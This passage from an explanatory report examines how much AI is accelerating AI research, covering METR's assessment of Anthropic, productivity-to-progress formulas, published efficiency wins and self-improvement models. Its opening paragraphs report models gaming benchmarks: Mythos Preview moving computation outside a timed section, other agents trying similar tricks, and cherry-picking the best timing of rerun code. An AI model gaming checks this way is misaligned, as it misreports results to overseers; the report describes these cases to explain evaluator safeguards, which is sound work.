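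An evaluator can prevent this by running each candidate in a separate process, where it can't reach the correct answers, and by testing it on *held-out inputs*, which the agent didn't have while writing the program. A kernel then gives wrong results if it returns a stored answer or works only for the one matrix size in the example. KernelShift runs every evaluation in a new process and hides the sizes of its roughly 1,600 test inputs. But its agents see their average speed on those inputs after each attempt, so they can still tune their code to the inputs without knowing the sizes. Google's test of AlphaEvolve's tiling rule was stricter in this respect, because it kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search.

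Held-out inputs don't help if the program can interfere with the timer. Mythos Preview once moved its computation outside the timed section in Anthropic's test, and agents tried similar tricks in early versions of METR's. METR responded by putting the timer and the accuracy check in files the agent couldn't edit. Before the timer starts, a protected program confirms that the model is still untrained, so an agent can't bring in one it trained earlier. The agent's code also has to submit the model's raw predictions so that the protected program can calculate the accuracy itself.

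Random variation can produce a false speedup even when nobody cheats. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the speedrun code. Suppose they were all equally fast, timings typically varied by 1% from run to run, and the agent averaged eight runs of each version. The averages would still vary by about 0.35% (1%/√8), and the fastest of the 650 would be ahead by about three times that, or 1.1%. This false gain would be as large as GPT-5.5's real improvement. Mythos Preview produced a false gain this way when it kept rerunning mostly identical code and logged the best reading.

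The remedy is to time the winning version again and ignore the timings used to select it. The new timings are as likely to be too high as too low, so a false gain shrinks toward zero while a real one remains. METR reran every version that seemed to be an advance more than 40 times, which in this example would reduce the variation to about 0.16%. KernelShift times both the new and the existing code 50 times per input. Repeated measurements of one finished kernel set differed by only 0.2%.

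An agent's results vary much more than that from run to run. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same 32 kernels three times, its average speedup varied by 4.5%, because it tried different ideas each time. METR ran each of its six models only once from record 78. METR's repeated timings make it fairly certain that Opus 4.8's code was faster than GPT-5.5's, but Opus 4.8 might not produce the faster code again if both models started over.

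## Anthropic's overall speed-up in 2026, and how little of it can be traced

METR's speedrun test measured how much a model working alone could speed up one small program. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic as a whole was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. It started with the company's overall progress instead of adding up individual improvements. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

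### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of the material it reviewed, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

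*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR chose its own methods and conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it does accept free use of their models.

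Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

### How AECI turns benchmark scores into a rate

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The index therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's method, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

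score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Software then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, for example, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. The second 10-point gain in ability adds far less to the score than the first.

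METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

Unreleased models matter a lot to this result. In the spring, Anthropic put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and Claude Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. But the next model it released, Claude Opus 4.7, was weaker than Mythos Preview and only 1 point above the earlier trend. Someone who knew only the public models could have seen a single jump followed by a return to that trend. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

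The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the shape of the curve in the formula above. That curve assumes a particular spread of easy and hard tasks within each benchmark. If a benchmark has more very hard tasks than the curve assumes, going from 88% to 98% takes more than 10 points of ability, and recent progress has been faster than it seems. When METR varied this assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

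METR's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of models, falling to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide to real ability.

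### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's training compute grew every year in both periods, so it can explain the acceleration only if its growth sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Extra chips for experiments are a separate factor, because they would help researchers find better methods without making any training run larger.

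Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but described this figure as subjective and substantially uncertain.

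Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast (2/1.2). If the new pace is instead 1.4, the estimate for all developers, the same 80% share would give a factor of about 1.3. Both calculations assume that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. Anthropic's staff were already using AI in 2025, so the true factors may be somewhat higher.

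### What Anthropic withheld

METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

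The redactions cover the two questions on which outsiders most need evidence: why METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and what might slow progress down. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out the first of these redactions. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't read the unredacted version. On the second question, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

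The hidden evidence may be less decisive than readers might assume. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

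METR's headline findings don't include any particular kernel, training method or other discovery by Claude. In the clearest published account of how AI helped, a researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. If one of those extra experiments leads to a better training method, the researcher who thought of the experiment will probably get the credit. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

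### Code, surveys and polls

Anthropic has published several figures on this kind of diffuse assistance. It reports that Claude's share of merged code had passed 80% by May 2026, and that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives the headline figure as 26%. That is the share of the work Claude leads, which doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and save almost no time if people could have done that quarter quickly themselves.

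When surveyed in March 2026, Anthropic's staff typically said that AI made them about 4 times as productive. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. In May, METR wrote that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They estimated that this second factor had been 1.3 a year earlier, and expected it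 to be 2.5 by March 2027.

Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, someone might have Claude diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. This could take ten hours by hand and ten minutes with Claude, which is 60 times as fast. But if she would never have made the diagram by hand, she has spent ten minutes and gained a mildly useful diagram.

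### From productivity to progress

In April, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Mythos Preview that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than fourfold, or about 40 times. Faster work doesn't speed up progress proportionally, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Much of the progress also comes from larger training runs, which don't depend on how fast anyone writes code.

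*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accepts this reasoning but disputes the size of the gap. Redwood Research first asks what "4 times as productive" means. In the strongest sense, which it calls *serial labor acceleration*, Anthropic would get as much done with AI as it would without AI if all its technical staff could do 4 hours of work in every hour. That would be worth much more than hiring 4 times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often get in one another's way.

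Redwood Research then estimates the effect on progress in two steps. If labor becomes *L* times as fast and the chips for experiments stay the same, research on algorithms speeds up by a factor of *L*^0.55. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs, so

pace of progress = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

For *L* = 4, the formula gives about 1.75, which is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. It reaches 2 at about 5.3. The formula gives these results for the various estimates of *L*:

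| Speed-up of labor (*L*) | Where the figure comes from | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's own guess for Anthropic | 1.2 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's estimate from the volume of code | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in March | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | The formula's requirement for doubling | 2.0 |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls in October | 2.9 |

At Anthropic's figure of 40, the formula gives more than 5, though Redwood Research trusts it only for speed-ups below about 30. Nobody has measured the exponent of 0.55, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold speed-up of labor would give a pace between 1.3 and 2.1. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in April could therefore depend on the exponent, which outsiders can only guess. Redwood Research's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't published its model or explained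 what it asked in its survey.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion and not METR's, started from the volume of code instead. He used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model, in which output depends on the amount of code and the amount of everything else a researcher does. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code and now produce *M* times as much of it, their output grows by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by a factor of 2.83. The result barely changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

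Using the same exponent of 0.55, Kwa calculates that this would speed up research and development by a factor of 1.77. The table lists 1.5 for the same speed-up of labor because Redwood Research's formula also includes the third of progress that comes from larger training runs.

The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, code output has increased about 4.4 times after adjusting for the extra lines. Kwa also thinks AI probably speeds up careful, high-stakes code less than routine code. With both corrections, his estimate for a researcher's speed-up falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. His central guess is 2.5, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding.

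A commenter on Kwa's post said his team can now test more product ideas, and test them faster, but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI research is like that, code volume could rise eightfold with little effect on the rate of discovery. The researcher who told METR that people now try far more ideas didn't say how many of those ideas had succeeded.

Cotra works backward from METR's result to estimate how much AI has sped up research labor. If AI has doubled progress while training compute grew at its usual rate, research on algorithms must be more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to 3 times. She assumes that labor and experiment chips matter equally, so labor must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. She guesses that labor is now about 10 times as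 fast.

This is close to the 12-times speed-up in the Slack polls, and Cotra finds the match surprising. It's weak confirmation, since people in such polls may be reporting how fast they finish tasks instead of how much the work is worth. But it is evidence against Anthropic's April estimate that doubling requires a speed-up of about 40 times. If that were right, a company whose staff claimed only 12 times should still have been well short of doubling, and METR thinks Anthropic probably wasn't.

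### Why nobody has settled this with a trial

A randomized trial could replace these guesses. Researchers would randomly allow AI on some tasks and not on others, then compare how long the tasks took. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is one reason to be wary of Anthropic's surveys.

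METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI, and the interval also included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

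The true saving was therefore probably larger than METR measured, and the bias grows as AI gets more useful. A trial at Anthropic would have the same problem and would disrupt research, since some of the company's researchers would have to work without Claude. It would also measure only how fast people finish tasks, so the company would still need a formula like Redwood Research's to estimate the effect on progress.

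### Anthropic's changing verdict

In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was "well short of" its threshold, a sustained doubling due to AI. By August, its conclusion had changed. In the public version of that month's risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR read a fuller, private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public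 wording was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it made the estimate seem further below 2 than it was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day as the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both judgments can be right, because crossing the threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

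In early November, Anthropic said in the securities filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than the progress it had observed from current ones.

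The policy treats observed and expected acceleration alike, so the practical result is the same. But the statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate that progress had probably already doubled, because Anthropic committed only to a forecast.

### A large acceleration with few named discoveries

If METR is right, Anthropic made an extra year's worth of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, and AI accounts for nearly ten months of it. Outsiders can't trace those months to specific discoveries by Claude. Three explanations are plausible, and each may be partly true.

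Anthropic may be keeping the discoveries secret. A new training method is worth more to the company if competitors don't have it, and Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information of that kind. But data on how it divides its chips, or how well its latest training runs are going, could help competitors just as much, so the redactions are only weak evidence of hidden discoveries. When Anthropic followed up on staff claims of major contributions by Mythos Preview in the spring, the contributions turned out to be smaller than thought, or of a different kind.

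The help may instead be spread over thousands of small tasks. This fits what Anthropic has published on code and the researcher's account of trying ideas that people used to skip. A company that runs several times as many experiments could improve its models much faster even if people thought of every idea. This explanation has the most public evidence, but the evidence mainly shows that AI is doing more of the work. Estimates of how much this speeds up progress still depend on METR's judgment.

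Alternatively, the acceleration may be smaller than it looks, or owe less to AI. AECI measures performance on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest tasks to train a model on. METR leaves open how far the gains extend to messier work. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up.

The spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also explain part of the change. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability showed faster progress since 2023. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline period, which began in March 2024, mixes the slower trend with the faster one. Some of the later acceleration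 could therefore come from a method that people introduced before AI was helping much.

These objections apply most strongly to the 1.9 figure. METR's overall judgment also draws on internal evidence, and if there were no acceleration, that evidence would have to be misleading in the same direction. METR's researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and according to Mowshowitz they hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

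## How much the traceable wins explain, and what they leave out

METR's assessment implies that AI gave Anthropic nearly ten months of extra progress in a year. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule saved Google 1% in training Gemini, which is worth about three days. The published wins account for far less than ten months, though these are different companies and Anthropic may be keeping discoveries secret.

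### What the cases have in common

The table compares the main cases, with METR's speedrun test added as a reference point.

| Problem | Baseline | Evaluator | What people did | Measured effect | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centers | A rule that engineers had worked on for about a decade | Simulator with past workloads | Reduced the problem to one function, built the simulator | 0.7% of fleet capacity recovered | None of the 0.7%; the formula is public |
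| Tiling rule for a Gemini kernel | Experts' own rule | Timing on real chips | Chose the kernel, built the test | Kernel 23% faster, training 1% shorter | None |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Heavily optimized circuit | Verification tools | Chose the circuit, checked the edit | None published | None |
| AlphaChip layouts | Human layouts and commercial software | Estimated wire length, congestion and density | Designed and trained the system | Beat two commercial tools on most of 20 blocks | On public designs, other methods gave shorter wires |
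| Kernels for a Meta ads model | Compiled code and chip makers' libraries | Output check and timing on the chip | Set the goal, wrote reference documents | Over 60% more throughput | None |
| Splitting requests at OpenAI | A fixed number of chunks | Not published | Worked with Codex; division unclear | Token generation over 20% faster | None |
| OpenAI's serving kernels | Earlier production code | Correctness tools; timing method not published | Chose the area, trained the model to write kernels | Serving costs 20% lower | None |
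| NanoGPT speedrun (test only) | Nearly two years of contest records | Training time to a fixed accuracy | Built the test, then left the models alone | 1.5% faster | The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of the gain |

Wherever the evaluator is known, the AI system could score an idea without waiting for a person's opinion. Each change also replaced only one piece of software, such as a scheduling formula or a kernel, so a mistake was fairly easy to find and undo. The baseline stayed the same during the search, so a better score meant a better program.

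These conditions help an AI system find an improvement, and they also help a company measure it and trace it to the AI. A good idea for a new training method is harder to measure and trace, because it may take months to test, and by then several people and models will have changed it. So the list of traceable wins leaves out most work of this kind, whether or not AI is good at it.

The cases differ in how long the AI keeps working. AlphaEvolve discovered a scheduling formula that Google then ran for over a year without further help from AlphaEvolve. Meta has a continuing need for KernelEvolve because its networks and chips keep changing, and each change requires new kernels. OpenAI's engineers likewise use Sol to keep adjusting the routing rules.

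The wins also differ in what they save. The tiling rule saved chip time and, according to Google, months of engineers' work. ArchAgent's cache policies have so far saved only design work, because nobody has built them into a processor. Saved chip time converts fairly directly into progress, but estimating the progress from saved labor also requires assuming how much faster research goes when people finish their tasks sooner.

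### From a saving to days of progress

If a company saves a share *s* of the computing needed to train a model, its efficiency rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If efficiency normally grows by a factor of *g* a year, it grows by *g*^(*t*/365) in *t* days. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the number of days of ordinary progress that the saving is worth:

days = 365 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

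For a 1% saving and *g* = 3, this is 365 × 0.01005/1.0986, or 3.3 days.

The formula covers only computing used for training. Google's 0.7% doesn't count, because the scheduling rule deals with ordinary processors and memory. OpenAI's 20% saving in serving counts only as far as training also involves generating text. If generating text made up half of a training run, and the saving carried over in full, the run would need 10% less computing, equivalent to 35 days.

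A one-off saving raises the level of progress but not its rate. Suppose two companies each triple their efficiency every year, and one installs the tiling rule on January 1. That puts it 3.3 days ahead of the other. A year later, both have tripled their efficiency, and the lead is still 3.3 days. To increase its lead, the company has to find another saving that its rival doesn't.

To double the pace of efficiency growth at *g* = 3, a company would need about 109 extra savings a year, or one every 3.3 days, each cutting the remaining computing by 1%. They couldn't all come from one kernel. Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel that AlphaEvolve tuned would save only 5.3% of Gemini's training time, or 18 days.

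The threshold in Anthropic's policy is harder to reach through 1% savings, because it concerns overall progress, including growth in computing. In the policy's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which would take about 219 extra savings of 1% each. At the ninefold pace, a 1% saving is worth only 1.7 days of progress.

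Cheaper experiments could speed up every later discovery, but the boost fades as ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as total research effort, which combines researchers, chips for experiments and AI agents. In their model, before counting any feedback from better AI, a permanent 1% increase in research effort would eventually raise efficiency by about 1%, without permanently speeding up its growth. Making experiments 1% cheaper would raise efficiency by less, because chips are only part of the effort.

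### How fast efficiency is growing

The answer depends on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary widely. The common figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6.

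*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that study with three other estimates. The first, 3.2, is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The second, 2.5, is for image recognition. The third, 1.09, counts only the improvements to language models that help equally at every model size. The paper's weighted average is 2.5.

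The 1.09 figure is so low because the largest improvements help big models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. For very small models, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than hardware gave over the same period.

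*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, concludes that people have mistaken the Transformer's growing advantage for a series of new discoveries. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 1.3x a year, though its author admits to having no experience training language models.

Other estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of 10 for the whole process of building a model, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10 from direct comparisons between models, but the results range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability. Such a model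 can learn from existing stronger ones, so 60 is probably too high for a company building the world's most capable model.

| Growth in efficiency per year (*g*) | What the estimate covers | Value of a 1% saving | Value of a 20% saving | Extra 1% savings a year to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Changes that help models of every size equally | 41 days | 905 days | 9 |
| 1.3 | The core learning method since 2018 | 14 days | 310 days | 26 |
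| 2.5 | Tadepalli's weighted average | 4.0 days | 89 days | 91 |
| 3 | Training language models, rounded | 3.3 days | 74 days | 109 |
| 10 | The whole process of building a model | 1.6 days | 35 days | 229 |
| 60 | Catching up with existing models | 0.9 days | 20 days | 407 |

A saving is worth more days when *g* is low, because ordinary progress would take longer to achieve the same saving. For a leading developer, a *g* between 2.5 and 10 seems most plausible, which makes the tiling rule worth between 1.6 and 4 days.

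Another weakness of the comparison is that most estimates of *g* count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model. A faster kernel carries out the same operations in less time, so Google's 1% saving wouldn't appear in those estimates. The formula treats faster kernels and fewer operations as equivalent because both let a company train a better model on the same chips.

### Early self-improvement

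Some people see the wins as the beginning of recursive self-improvement, and if gains compound, the first ones should be small. Tadepalli writes that a version of this loop "already operates today", and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind calls it a major factor in his lab's recent progress. They can point to Gemini models that have shortened the training of later Gemini models, and to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the training of its own draft model. On Anthropic's optimization exercise, the speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times in about a year.

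But a loop can exist without getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI could keep accelerating progress by itself, with no extra researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- how much efficiency improves when research effort increases, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when efficiency improves, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index

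The product has to exceed 1, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive over that period, as they said in March, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% a point, they would have become more than 9 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's October polls can't simply replace the fourfold one, because it is for a stronger model, which would presumably also score higher on the index.

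Tadepalli's model leaves the question more open. He assumes that for AI research to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and also do more research with each chip. Otherwise, either a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work, or the tasks left to people limit progress. Both improved fast enough in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration, since the simulations depend on noisy data and leave out the chips needed for experiments.

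The published wins fit a temporary boost better than a lasting one. Even if AI doubled the speed of a whole training run by raising its chips from half to full use, the gain would be worth 230 days of progress at *g* = 3, and nobody could repeat it. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary boosts "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with the basic design of networks. Progress slows once the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the cost.

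Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect a similar pattern, in which AI agents take the easy gains and then stall. A stronger model can then make further gains. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post on the same work, estimates very loosely that the agents of March 2026 could advance an optimization problem about as far as a month of professional effort would.

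The jumps could still add up if strong new models arrive often enough. If each quarter's model cut training costs by another 20%, the savings would equal 296 days of efficiency progress a year at *g* = 3, and efficiency would grow about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI reported gains of about 20% in both April and July, but these were in serving rather than training, and at least the first was measured against a simple rule. Two gains are also too few to show that a company can keep finding them.

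### Ordinary automation

The same wins can look like another step in a long history of programming tools. Compilers have sped up programmers' code for decades, and hyperparameter search software tries many training settings and keeps the best. People built both with the help of earlier computers, yet few would call either self-improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a loose enough definition of self-improvement would cover almost any technology in history.

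Earlier automation, such as compilers and automatic tuning, also helped efficiency grow threefold a year, so a new tool that finds similar savings may only keep that growth going. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that AI research in general may need more automation just to maintain its current pace.

In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, which spend longer waiting for one another, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. The rewrite makes the chips 1.5 times as productive, but it only restores the efficiency the company had before it expanded. Counting both the full power of the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain from the software would therefore count the same progress twice. The same would be true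 if an AI system had rewritten the software.

Google's cases fit this account well. Ordinary synthesis software also found the unnecessary bits that AlphaEvolve found in the TPU circuit. The tiling rule competes with automatic tuning, and AlphaChip competes with simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s.

Sol's work, as OpenAI describes it, is less like hyperparameter search, which needs a person to list the settings to try. Sol looked for calculations that the system could skip or do in advance, tried different structures for a draft model, and stepped in when the model's training became unstable. The gains so far may be ordinary, but no earlier programming tool improved at so many research tasks with each new version. A better language model can help with kernels, debugging and the analysis of results all at once, while a better compiler doesn't make anyone better at debugging an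 experiment.

### A lower bound on AI's contribution

The wins can also serve as a minimum estimate of AI's contribution, because they leave out nearly all of its everyday help. Anthropic conceded something similar when it wrote that checking only positive claims about Claude creates a selection bias.

Evidence that AI helps with everyday work is growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code that would take very high effort on about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. If a researcher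 takes Claude's advice on which experiment to run next, her company could benefit a great deal without anyone recording a discovery.

Even modest everyday help from AI would outweigh the published savings in training. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that AI made Anthropic's researchers 4 times as productive in the spring. He prefers an estimate of 1.6 times, which he thinks would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. At that pace, a company would gain 73 extra days of progress in a year. If annual progress is ninefold, as in the policy's example, matching that gain would take about 44 separate savings of 1%.

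However, the sum of the published gains isn't a lower bound on AI's contribution, because Google might have achieved some of them without AI, such as AlphaChip's layouts or part of the tiling rule's 1%. A sound lower bound would count only the gains a company would have missed without AI, and no company has published that figure for any of its wins.

### A sample of easily scored problems

The cases may also be a poor sample of AI research, because nearly all of them are problems that a computer can score. Cunningham and Shetty write that many people, including the mathematician Terence Tao and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now say AI contributes to frontier research but picks only "low-hanging fruit".

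Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs only 30 times as large. An automated search that tested designs in small, quick runs would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage in larger ones. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, researchers also took until 2022 to correct the balance between model size and training data, partly because finding the error required many expensive runs. An AI system that relies on a fast evaluator is poorly suited to making discoveries like these.

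The same essay's rough estimates suggest that work like kernel tuning produced only a small share of past progress. Training a model with GPT-2's abilities now costs about 600 times less than it did in 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better data for 8, and optimization for a particular setup, which includes kernels, for 2.5. Excluding hardware, optimization accounts for about a fifth of the progress on a logarithmic scale. This split is a guess, but kernels could be the main source of progress only if data mattered far less than the essay supposes.

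AI may already contribute a lot to training data. Companies use strong models to write training material for weaker ones, and according to the essay, this is the main reason a given level of ability gets cheaper to run every year. Hardly anyone would call a million useful practice problems a discovery, and no single problem has a measurable effect.

Forecasters also seem to learn little from AI's success on easily scored tasks. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey from August 2025, 8 experts and 10 experienced forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters. The forecasters' median rose to 18% when they were asked to suppose that AI did better than people on month-long, open-ended research projects. Both groups thought they would learn much less from AI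 beating people on a set of day-long, automatically scored tasks, partly because many of them already expected that to happen.

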